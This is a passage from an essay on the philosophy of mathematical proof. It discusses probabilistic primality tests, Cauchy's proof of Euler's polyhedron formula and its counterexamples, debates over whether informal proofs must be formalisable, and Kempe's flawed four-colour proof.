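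A base that proves a number composite in this way is called a witness, and one witness is enough. A pass does not prove that the number is prime, because a composite number can pass for some bases. For 561 there are eight such bases: 50, 101, 103, 256, 305, 458, 460 and 511. Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases. If we choose each base independently at random, a composite number passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 50 rounds this is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

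The person running the test supplies the randomness by choosing the bases. In the twin prime estimate, mathematicians presume that x and x + 2 are unrelated, and they may have overlooked a connection. Rabin's theorem covers every odd composite number, so no overlooked pattern in n can raise the limit on the chance of error, provided that the choice of bases is independent of n.

### From the limit to the chance that n is prime

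The figure 4⁻⁵⁰ is an upper bound on the chance that a composite number passes the test, not on the chance that a number that has passed is composite. If someone multiplies two large primes and tests the product, any pass is a mistake, however many rounds are run. To get the probability that n is prime after it passes, we also need a prior, which is our credence before the test that n is prime.

By the prime number theorem, a random odd number with a thousand digits has a prior probability of about 1 in 1,150 of being prime. Among 1,150 such numbers, we therefore expect one prime and 1,149 composites. In the worst case, a quarter of the remaining composites pass each round, so about 1,149/1,024, or 1.1, pass five rounds, as does the one prime. A number that has passed five rounds could therefore be slightly more likely to be composite than prime, even though a composite passes five rounds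 less than one time in a thousand.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a credence on new evidence, gives the general formula:

P(composite, given k passes) ≤ 4⁻ᵏ × P(composite)/P(prime)

After fifty rounds the right-hand side is 1,149 × 8 × 10⁻³¹, or about 10⁻²⁷. Only someone whose prior was around one in 10³⁰ would still be in doubt. (The worst case is also very pessimistic, since most large composites fail far more often than three times in four.)

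Standard probability theory doesn't allow this prior. Whether n is prime follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly rational person who accepted the axioms would already have a credence of 0 or 1. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replies that such a person would know every theorem in advance and could not do mathematics. Philosophers have proposed weaker rules that allow uncertainty about a calculation nobody has done, though none is fully satisfactory.

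### Fallis's challenge

Encryption software relies on randomized primality tests, but the list of the largest known primes includes only numbers that have been proved prime. David Harel wrote in 1989 that very probable answers are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", though apparently not for mathematics. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes this remark and looks for a reason why mathematicians reject such answers.

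Greater certainty cannot be the reason mathematicians prefer proofs to probabilistic primality tests. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, has a proof of around 10,000 pages spread over hundreds of papers. Easwaran grants that it almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Experts expect to be able to repair them, but that expectation hardly justifies putting the chance of a fatal error below one in a billion. For a random thousand-digit number, 21 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test bring the chance of error below one in a billion, even after allowing for the low prior probability that such a number is prime. If mathematicians accept the long proof and reject the test, they are not using a low chance of error to decide what counts as a proof.

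Fallis first argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason, one concerning truth or knowledge, to reject such evidence. The 2002 paper compares the random test with trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to √n and counts as a proof. For a hundred-digit number, trial division takes about 10⁵⁰ steps, so a machine that erred once in 10²⁰ steps would make about 10³⁰ errors. Fifty rounds of the random test take fewer than 20,000 squarings, so the same machine would almost certainly make no errors.

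Other candidate reasons also fail. Understanding can't be the reason, because trial division doesn't explain why a number is prime either. Mistakes in a proof are not always easier to find later than mistakes in a random test. Fallis describes two groups of topologists who proved contradictory results and could not find the error in either proof, while anyone who suspects a mistake in a random test can try more bases.

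The most natural candidate for a difference is that a proof guarantees its conclusion as long as nobody has made a mistake. Fallis answers that published proofs leave gaps. For example, Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, on the limits of what a mathematical theory can prove about itself, in 1931 without a full proof, and the first full proof did not appear until 1939. This answer is weaker than the others, because somebody may be able to write out the missing steps, and the completed argument would then guarantee the theorem. When a number has passed a primality test fifty times, there are no missing steps that would turn those results into a guarantee that it is prime.

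Fallis accepts that a correct proof rules out error in principle and that a correctly run random test does not. He argues, however, that this difference does not actually benefit people who make mistakes.

### Trusting the author's random choices

Easwaran concedes Fallis's points for the sake of argument but proposes a benefit Fallis had not considered, transferability. An argument is transferable if a competent expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without having to trust the author. Deductive proofs have this property, and so do proof sketches if experts can see how to fill the gaps.

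A reader of a published random test cannot tell from the calculations whether the bases were chosen at random. Suppose an author claims that the composite number 561 is prime and publishes the eight bases it passes, with all the calculations. A reader who repeats the calculations will find no mistake. If the author had drawn the bases at random, a composite number would have had at most a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all eight. But the author could have picked them because 561 passes them, and the published calculations would be the same.

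Fixing the bases in advance, say by taking them from the digits of π, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an author who chooses the number can pick a composite number that passes the test for those bases. For example, 3,215,031,751 passes for the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, although it is 151 × 751 × 28,351.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that readers can run the test themselves with their own random bases. They already do something similar with proofs. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader cross-multiplies and another compares decimals, and nobody minds the difference. Jackson thinks that allowing readers only deductive reasoning assumes the point in dispute. Easwaran had anticipated part of this, arguing that the reader's random test consists of different steps from the author's, so the author has passed on a method of gathering evidence but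 not an argument. Fallis (2011), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledges a gap in the earlier case, which had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians.

Transferability does not mark the difference in kind between proofs and heuristic arguments. A reader who picks her own bases doesn't have to trust the author, but she still has no guarantee that n is prime. The twin prime estimate convinces most experts who follow its steps, yet nobody calls it a proof. Easwaran himself observes that Edmund Gettier's philosophical argument about the nature of knowledge transfers as well as any mathematical one. Transferability is still useful, because a community whose arguments are all transferable can recheck everything it believes without treating anyone as an authority.

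The demand for transferability is therefore best seen as a sensible convention about what to publish. Experimental scientists do not follow it, because their readers have to trust that the experiments took place as described. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should keep the convention.

### Knowledge without proof

Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, rejects the assumption that only a proof can give knowledge of a mathematical statement. Paseau sets aside knowledge from hearsay, such as knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true because experts say so. In one argument, Paseau surveys the accounts of knowledge that philosophers take seriously. On some, knowledge is a true belief with a good justification. Others require that a reliable process produced the belief, or that the person could not easily have been wrong. Paseau finds that each account either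 allows knowledge from strong evidence without proof or does not apply to mathematics.

Paseau says this argument is not conclusive, and that seems right. Philosophers developed most of these accounts with everyday and scientific knowledge in mind, so it isn't surprising that they don't single out proof.

Hamami argues for the opposite conclusion in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, using an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three quarters are black. The balls correspond to bases and the black balls to witnesses. Someone draws fifty balls, putting each one back, and all are white. If she now knows that every ball is white, she also knows that the next ball won't be black. But this resembles knowing before a lottery is drawn that a ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that anyone knows that from the odds alone. Hamami concludes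 that fifty passes do not give knowledge that n is prime. They can still make it reasonable to believe that it is.

Paseau thinks the best mathematical cases are unlike lotteries. Before the draw, the holder of a winning ticket has the same evidence as everyone else, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have produced different test results. Hamami replies that this doesn't help with predicting the result for the next base, because in the rare case where all the earlier bases were misleading, the tester would still expect the next one to pass.

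The problem with this reply is that much the same thing happens with proofs. A mathematician who has overlooked an error in a long proof will also expect the next reader to find nothing wrong. Hamami has a better argument, taken from the philosopher Martin Smith, that a belief counts as knowledge only if its turning out to be false would need explaining. An error in a proof needs explaining, since somebody must have misjudged a particular step, but an unlucky draw does not. This separates the two cases by the type of error, not by how likely it is. Fallis had already considered a similar idea, that mathematicians don't want to be wrong through bad luck, and could not see why this should matter so much to them.

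### Tests without random choices

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS test, which always gives a proof and makes no random choices. It builds on the old fact that n is prime exactly when it divides every coefficient in the expansion of (x + 1)ⁿ except the first and last. For n = 5 the middle coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5. For n = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. A hundred-digit number has far too many coefficients to check, so the AKS test compares much shorter remainders of these expansions, and its inventors proved that these comparisons are enough.

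The running time of the AKS test grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, while trial division's grows exponentially. No earlier test had achieved this without either random choices or an unproved assumption. At least for primes, the discovery undermined one defence of random tests, that the alternative is a hopelessly long proof. Fallis allowed that AKS might be more reliable than the random test, but noted that mathematicians would still accept trial division as proof, so reliability still could not explain their attitude. Programmers mostly kept using random tests because they are much faster.

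The Miller–Rabin calculation can itself be a proof. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster showed that no composite number below about 3.3 × 10²⁴ passes for all thirteen prime bases from 2 to 41, so a number below that limit that passes all thirteen must be prime. For larger numbers, the same calculation gives only evidence, because the theorem doesn't rule out exceptions there.

Miller's original 1976 version also made no random choices. The version in the course notes *The Miller-Rabin Test* tries every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 bases for a hundred-digit number. Until Alpöge's proof, the test was certain to be correct only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true, but now its calculations amount to a proof.

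Alpöge's proof is a hard case for Easwaran's criterion, because no reader can consider its 17 million lines one by one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports rechecking all 175,187 files, then checking everything the theorems depend on with a second, independently written program. Neither check found an error. Easwaran regards computer proofs as borderline cases of transferability, because any reader can rerun exactly the same steps but has to rely on a machine to do it.

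## Euler's polyhedron formula and what an informal proof leaves out

Unlike the result of a Miller–Rabin primality test, an ordinary published proof comes with no bound on its chance of error. Readers judge each step from training and experience and fill in whatever the author left out, so a false assumption in the omitted steps can go unnoticed for decades. The best-known example comes from proofs of Euler's polyhedron formula.

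A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. In 1750 Euler noticed a pattern in the number of vertices (corners) V, edges E and faces F:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler had no strict proof of the formula at first, but he wrote that it had worked in so many cases that it undoubtedly held for any solid. He had told Goldbach much the same about even numbers eight years earlier, but the polyhedron formula turned out to be false for some solids.

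### Cauchy's proof

Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof dates from 1811. The philosopher Imre Lakatos retells it in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), set in an imaginary classroom where the pupils attack the proof, with footnotes on the real mathematicians who made the same arguments. The proof has three steps.

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. A cube becomes a small square inside a large one, with lines joining their corners. It still has 8 vertices and 12 edges but only 5 faces, so the total V − E + F is now 1. We have to show that the total is 1 for every such flat network.
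2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. For the cube, five diagonals give 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take the triangles away one by one. Each time we lose either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex. Neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

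Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. Ernest de Jonquières wrote in 1890 that Cauchy had made the formula "absolutely indubitable".

The third step is false as stated. If we remove a triangle from the middle of the cube's network, we remove no edges or vertices, so the total drops by 1. Taking triangles only from the boundary is not enough to fix this. In a badly chosen order, removing the eighth of the cube's ten triangles takes away two edges and no vertex, which raises the total by 1 and leaves two separate triangles. The proof therefore needs an order that avoids this. One always exists if the flat network is a disc without holes, but that is a further theorem, which Cauchy treated as obvious.

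These failures don't refute the formula, which is true of the cube. Lakatos calls them local counterexamples because they refute a step of the proof, while a global counterexample refutes the conclusion.

### Solids that break the formula

Within about two years of Cauchy's proof, Simon Lhuilier found a global counterexample in a friend's mineral collection. Some of the transparent crystals had an opaque crystal inside. Similarly, a cube with a cubic hollow has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its total is 4 instead of 2. More exceptions followed, and people responded by tightening the definitions of "polyhedron", "face" and "edge". The table gives the counts for each solid and the requirement that excludes it.

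| Solid | V − E + F | New requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface in one piece |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge |
| Two tetrahedra sharing a vertex | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | We can get from any face to any other without passing through a vertex |
| Kepler's "urchin", with 12 five-pointed stars as faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The sides of a face meet only at vertices |
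| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point there is a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | Every edge has two ends |

Whether the urchin satisfies the formula depends on how we define a face. If we count its 60 visible triangles as faces instead of the 12 stars, we get 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, as the formula requires.

Lakatos calls this way of saving a theorem "monster-barring" and objects that it is always ad hoc. De Jonquières proposed the plane test to exclude the picture frame, apparently without noticing that it also excludes some ordinary dented solids. In 1860 Richard Baltzer even suggested giving solids that break the formula another name, in which case the theorem could never fail, but we would learn nothing about solids from it.

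A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails for the new solid and make it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the picture frame fail at the first step, because neither will stretch flat after losing a face. A "crested" cube, which has a smaller cube sitting in the middle of one face, fails at the second step. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, so V − E + F = 3. The face around the small cube is a ring, and a line from its outer boundary to its inner boundary adds an edge without adding a face, because it does not cut the ring in two.

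In *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, Bağçe and Başkent (2009) trace how these failures led to a better theorem, which says that the formula holds for any polyhedron that can be stretched flat once a face is removed and whose faces have no holes. The failures also led to a more general theorem, which says that V − E + F = 2 − 2g if the surface is in one piece with g tunnels through it and the faces have no holes. The picture frame has one tunnel, so this formula correctly gives a total of 0.

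A picture frame without mitred corners has one ring-shaped face at the front and another at the back. It satisfies Euler's formula, since V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, even though both steps of Cauchy's proof fail for it. The tunnel lowers the total by 2 and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1, so checking the formula on this solid would have supported it only because these effects cancel.

### Does criticism make proof a matter of degree?

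Lakatos concludes that informal mathematics grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism", rather than by accumulating theorems that nobody can doubt. In his classroom dialogue, a proof breaks a conjecture into smaller claims so that critics have more to criticize. His main target is formalism, the identification of mathematics with formal systems. He thinks the case study also challenges, though only by implication, the belief that people can reach mathematical truth and know that they have reached it.

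This history gives some support to the view that proofs differ from heuristic arguments only in degree. Cauchy's readers accepted an argument, and a counterexample found in a crystal collection later refuted its conclusion. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023) discusses a pattern that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised for everyday reasoning. For example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is British, unless his parents were foreigners. Cauchy's original proof fits this pattern fairly well. The solid is a polyhedron, so presumably its total is 2, unless it has a tunnel, a hollow or a ring-shaped face.

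But the crystal showed that one of Cauchy's premises was false, namely that every polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed. A large exception to Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, would leave every premise of the search true. The repaired theorem excludes each exception in its hypotheses, so no solid with a hollow or tunnel can refute it, whereas checking a million more solids would not have protected the original formula from such counterexamples.

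The list of conditions may still be incomplete. As Bağçe and Başkent point out, the class adds conditions only where somebody has already found a counterexample, and every proof relies on further assumptions that nobody has thought to state. To say that heuristic arguments and proofs differ in kind, we need some point at which no more hidden assumptions have to be stated.

### The Standard View

Many philosophers and mathematicians place that point at formal proof. According to the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if and only if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, criticise the view and distinguish several versions of it.

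In Hamami's version, which is the most demanding, a proof is rigorous if and only if a mathematician could translate it into a formal proof as a matter of routine. On this view, trained readers have learned procedures for breaking a step into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach steps they already know to be valid.

Jody Azzouni proposed in 2004 that an informal proof indicates a formal one, meaning that it convinces mathematicians a formal proof exists without necessarily containing the information needed to write it. This would explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. Azzouni later stopped saying that informal proofs "indicate" formal ones and wrote instead of "inference packages", ways of reasoning about a topic that let people skip the formal details.

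Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts that producing the formal version may take real work, including filling gaps and correcting small mistakes, but asks how readers can tell that a formal version exists. One bad step invalidates a formal proof. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging them all correctly is about 37% for 100 steps and less than 2% for 400. Formal proofs of quite simple results can have thousands of steps.

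Avigad answers that mathematicians organise their work so that small mistakes do little damage. They divide proofs into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one) that readers can check and repair separately. They state lemmas in general terms, which makes false ones easier to refute. They also look for several routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is less than 2%. As with twin primes, independence is a risky assumption, because routes that share a hidden premise will fail together if it is false. Avigad counts the search for counterexamples among these safeguards and cites Lakatos in support. On this account, the pupils' criticism helps a community find out whether a formal proof exists, so it does not conflict with the Standard View.

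If the Standard View is right, everyday proofs differ in kind from heuristic arguments, although both leave things out. Somebody could fill the gaps in a correct proof until the conclusion followed from the axioms. Nobody can do this for the Goldbach search, because the missing piece is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The gaps in the repaired version of Cauchy's argument can be filled, but those in the original can't, because its conclusion is false and so can't follow from true axioms. Whether a proof has a formal version is a yes-or-no question, even though readers may be more or less sure of the answer.

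The defender still has to say which axioms are allowed, because Goldbach's conjecture has a one-line proof in any system that takes it as an axiom. Avigad relies on the axioms and rules that nearly all mathematicians share, which seems enough in practice.

### Lost meaning and many translations

Yehuda Rav began the modern debate in 1999 by imagining an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent most of their concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Rav also argued that formalising a proof removes its connection to its subject. In an informal proof about polyhedra, the reader pictures rubber stretching. A formal version might replace the rubber with a continuous one-to-one mapping, or with lists of which edges border which faces. A program can check this version, and the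 check requires no notion of a solid.

Defenders can accept most of this. They need only claim that formal proofs settle correctness, and informal proofs can still have other virtues. Avigad adds that appeals to meaning and understanding do not yet explain what makes a proof correct. And if rigour had nothing to do with formal proof, it would be hard to explain why people who try to formalise an accepted proof generally succeed.

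Fenner Tanswell objected in 2015 that one informal proof has many formalisations, often in different systems. Cauchy's proof, once repaired, could become a formal proof about continuous mappings or a quite different one about lists of edges. This makes it hard to maintain that the informal proof is correct because it stands for a particular formal proof. Avigad regards the variety as an advantage, because a reader who can see many ways to fill in the details has more reason to think that at least one works. His reply is enough to defend a difference in kind, which requires only that some formalisation exists, but it weakens the view that an informal proof is shorthand for a definite formal text.

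Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, poses a dilemma for Avigad. If an informal proof is just a string of symbols with some missing, the Standard View is trivial. If it is something more, translating it into a formal proof is creative work. The second option is a bigger problem for Hamami, who needs the translation to be routine, than for anyone who already expects it to be hard.

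### Is it the same proof?

DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, raise a difficulty that both sides had mostly overlooked. The Standard View has a thin reading, on which a proof is correct if some formal proof of its theorem exists. This reading is too generous, because it would make every bad argument for a provable theorem a correct proof. Even the Goldbach search would count if someone proved the conjecture by entirely different means. The view therefore needs a thick reading, on which the formal proof must correspond to the particular informal proof being judged.

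DeDeo and Duede divide correspondence into two conditions. The formal statement must adequately represent the original theorem, and the formal steps must track the original reasoning. They illustrate the second condition with a faulty version of Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, which contradicts the assumption that N is the largest. But M need not be prime just because no number from 2 to N divides it. If N = 5, then M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides but which equals 11 × 11. A formal proof of the theorem would not justify this faulty step.

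One extra sentence would repair the faulty step in this example. The argument still assumes that no prime exceeds N, so if M were composite, its smallest prime divisor would be at most N, which is impossible. The Standard View includes no rule for deciding whether a formal proof with this repair formalises the faulty proof or a better one, and many real proofs have similar gaps.

A formal statement can fail to represent the intended theorem even when a program accepts every step of its proof (a later section describes how such programs work). In an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, the definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number satisfied it. Any claim about all members of an empty set is true, so the formal theorem was correct but established nothing about actual primes.

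People who formalise proofs guard against this by testing definitions on many cases and by breaking the argument into many more explicit statements. The published proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets that are nearly closed under addition, has 17 labelled statements, while the formal version has at least 910 definitions and statements. A mathematician can check whether each one means what it should, which is usually easier than following the formal steps between them.

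DeDeo and Duede conclude that whether a formal proof corresponds to an informal one is an empirical matter, and that further evidence can always overturn a belief that it does. A formal proof may guarantee its own conclusion, but it can't make the informal proof in a journal certain, because our reasons for thinking that it shows the journal proof is correct are a heuristic argument. This limits what a reader can know about the journal proof but doesn't make that proof a heuristic argument, just as the chance of a mistake in multiplication limits our confidence in the product without changing the rules of arithmetic.

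### Correct proofs and valuable ones

Weatherall and Wolfson go further than the other critics. They hold that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value". By this they mean that the proof is well suited to what proofs do for mathematicians.

They argue that correctness is not sufficient, because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may be impossible to understand. But they allow that merely knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. This help seems to be a large part of what mathematicians want from a proof, and it depends on the proof being correct.

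Their case against necessity relies on fruitful mistakes. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded the branch of topology that now includes Euler's formula, but it contained so many errors that he wrote five supplements. One false claim in this work led to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century. Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out as the second volume of Frege's work was going to press. Efforts to resolve the contradiction shaped modern logic.

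The natural reply is that these works were valuable but did not prove the claims they got wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate this reply, and grant that an incorrect argument justifies nothing by itself and that the word "proof" applies only to arguments that succeed. They also doubt that there could be an accepted proof that no formal system can express, because logicians would design a new system to express it. On this reading, their thesis and a modest Standard View can both be true. Even Avigad called an AI-completed formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing proof "close to worthless" on its own, since nobody had doubted the result.

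Weatherall and Wolfson's deeper disagreement with the Standard View is about whether formal logic or mathematical practice comes first as the standard. Logicians designed formal systems to fit the proofs that mathematicians already accepted, which explains why formalisation usually succeeds. Avigad had used that success as evidence for the Standard View. Weatherall and Wolfson instead regard logic as a mathematical model of mathematical practice. On their view, rejecting a proof because it doesn't fit the model would be like saying that Mercury is in error when it departs from its Newtonian orbit. But a standard that starts as a description can still correct us later. Thermometer makers first checked their instruments against what felt hot and cold, and we now trust a thermometer over our hands. When a formalisation breaks down at a particular step, mathematicians usually look for a mistake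 in that step before they question the logic.

In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) uses the term "simil-proof" for arguments that look like proofs to competent readers and have no obvious errors, whether or not they are correct. Cauchy's argument was a simil-proof, and so was Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem. De Toffoli thinks simil-proofs can justify belief, because if only genuine proofs could, diligent people would sometimes lack justification through no fault of their own. On this account, two readers can be equally justified when only one has a correct proof, so the difference in kind is between their arguments and not necessarily between their justifications.

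De Toffoli argues that the main purpose of mathematical justification is to make sure the community can correct its errors. Mathematicians did correct Cauchy's, but slowly. Lhuilier described the picture frame in 1812–13, and Louis Poinsot, an expert on polyhedra, still did not know of it in 1858.

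## Kempe's mistaken four-colour proof and Hume's doubt about all proofs

Lhuilier refuted Euler's formula, as Cauchy had stated it, by finding solids that break it. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem also contained a mistake, but no counterexample to the theorem could have exposed it, because the theorem is true. The theorem says that four colours are enough for any map of connected countries. Countries that share a stretch of border must differ in colour, but countries that meet only at a point need not (Thomas, *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, 1998). Francis Guthrie suggested the theorem in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published his proof in 1879, and it stood until Percy Heawood pointed out the flaw in 1890.

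### Two colour swaps

Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* describes how Kempe started from Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for a map with V corners, E borders and F countries, counting the sea as a country. Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. Each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives an average of 6 − 12/F borders per country. This is below 6, so some country has at most five borders.

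Suppose some maps need five colours, and take such a map with the fewest countries. Pick a country with at most five borders and merge it with a neighbour. The new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough. Restore the missing country, which needs a colour that none of its neighbours has. If it has two or three neighbours, at least one colour is free. If it has four or five, they may already use all four colours, and then some countries have to be recoloured.

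Kempe started from, say, a blue country and followed every path that runs only through blue and green countries. Mathematicians now call the countries on these paths a Kempe chain. Swapping blue and green throughout the chain leaves the map correctly coloured, because any blue or green country next to the chain already belongs to it. For a country with four neighbours, one swap is always enough to free a colour for it.

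The hard case is a country with five neighbours. Suppose that, in order around it, neighbour 1 is red, 2 is blue, 3 is yellow, 4 is blue and 5 is green. Kempe reasoned as follows.

1. If no red–yellow chain joins 1 to 3, swap red and yellow in the chain that starts at 3. This frees yellow. If no yellow–green chain joins 3 to 5, a similar swap frees yellow.
2. If both chains exist, the red–yellow chain and the middle country form a closed ring that cuts 2 off from 4 and 5. Swap blue and green in the chain that starts at 2. This turns 2 green and leaves 4 and 5 as they were.
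3. In the same way, the yellow–green chain cuts 4 off from 1 and 2. Swap blue and red in the chain that starts at 4. This turns 4 red.
4. The neighbours are now red, green, yellow, red and green, so the middle country can be blue.

Steps 2 and 3 are correct on their own, but we can't always do both. According to the course notes *The Four-Colour Theorem*, the two rings can cross at a yellow country, in which case the swaps can conflict. A green country that changes in step 2 may border a red country that changes in step 3, and both turn blue. Kempe had justified each swap for the original colouring but overlooked that the first swap can break the ring the second relies on.

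Heawood used the part of Kempe's argument that still held to prove that five colours are always enough. With five colours, the only hard case is a country whose five neighbours, numbered 1 to 5 in order around it, all have different colours. If a chain in the colours of 1 and 3 joins 1 to 3, it cuts 2 off from 4, so we can swap colours to give 2 the colour of 4. If no such chain exists, we can swap colours to give 1 the colour of 3. Either way we need only one swap, so two swaps can't conflict.

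In Lakatos's terms, Heawood had found a local counterexample. Mathematicians again had only heuristic evidence and partial results. By 1968 they had proved that four colours are enough for every map with up to 40 countries.

### A proof that nobody can read in full

Kempe's general plan was sound despite his mistake. To prove the theorem, it is enough to list arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, and none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Kempe listed four arrangements: a country with two, three, four or five borders. His argument failed for the country with five. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so it could be included in such a list. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the six countries around the diamond. Sixteen of them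 extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do so after swapping colours.

Heinrich Heesch found a way to prove that a list covers every map. He gave each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k. By Euler's formula, the charges always add up to 12. He then moved charge between countries according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and the list consists of the surroundings that make this possible.

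In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that used 487 rules for moving charge. They worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while a computer, allotted about 1,200 hours, tested some 2,000 arrangements. The largest arrangements were surrounded by 14 countries, which can be coloured in 199,291 different ways. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder arrangements by hand would take about five years of 40-hour weeks.

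The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it step by step, and that nobody could survey Appel and Haken's. He thought they had written a traditional proof with a gap and filled the gap with a well-designed experiment, so calling the result a theorem would change the meaning of "proof". Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. We don't reject a proof because students can't follow it, so we shouldn't reject one because professionals find it too long.

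Teller seems right about the argument, since whether the 2,000 arrangements have the required property is a fact of arithmetic, and if they do, the conclusion follows as strictly as any of Euclid's. But Tymoczko seems right about the reader, who has to rely on evidence that a machine worked properly to believe that the arrangements have this property. This doesn't clearly make hand calculation more trustworthy. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, and those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were.

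Running the program again does little to answer Tymoczko. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that repeated runs cannot reveal the most common cause of "computer" error, a mistake by the programmer. In 2000 Gonthier and colleagues formally proved that part of the code from a simpler 1995 version of the proof was correct. To settle whether they had proved the right statement about the code, they then formalised the entire theorem in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant like Lean, and finished in 2005. They proved once that a certain procedure approves only arrangements with the required property, then ran that procedure inside Coq, which dealt with up to 20 million cases for a single arrangement.

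The formal proof has about 60,000 lines, but *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) notes that nobody has to read them all to trust the theorem. Readers need to check only the definitions and the final statement, which are short enough to read through. For the rest, they rely on the proof checker Coq. The next section covers errors in proof checkers.

### Hume on mathematicians and merchants

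In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume had already drawn a general conclusion from the fact that mathematicians make mistakes.

1. The rules of mathematics are "certain and infallible".
2. People who apply the rules sometimes make mistakes.
3. So after any piece of reasoning, we should also judge how likely it is that we made a mistake, given how often we have been right and wrong before.
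4. This second judgement relies on experience, so it is only probable.
5. Our confidence in the result is therefore a matter of probability, however certain the rules are.

Hume supports this with two observations. A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve, and most of all when the whole learned world agrees. If the proof had made him certain at once, his confidence could not have grown. Merchants with long accounts also arrange their books so that errors show up, rather than relying on the certainty of arithmetic.

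Hume denies that very short calculations are exempt. He argues that we can shorten a long sum one number at a time until only two numbers are left, and that at no point does probability turn into knowledge. This part of his argument is less convincing, because a series of small steps can lead from a doubtful sum to one that nobody can seriously doubt, just as it can lead from a heap of sand to a single grain. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts that Hume's argument applies to ordinary calculations but notes that it may not apply to self-evident judgements.

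Millican illustrates the main point with a practical example. If a wrong solution to an equation would cost you $1,000, and you have solved such equations correctly 95% of the time, it is worth paying up to $50 to insure against a mistake, even though the method is infallible if you follow it correctly.

Hume's first premise already grants that proofs differ in kind from other arguments, since the rules are certain. He doubts that people apply them reliably. Kempe's proof is a good example, except that Hume was too optimistic about the assent of the learned world, which the proof had for eleven years despite its mistake.

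### Doubt about one's own doubts

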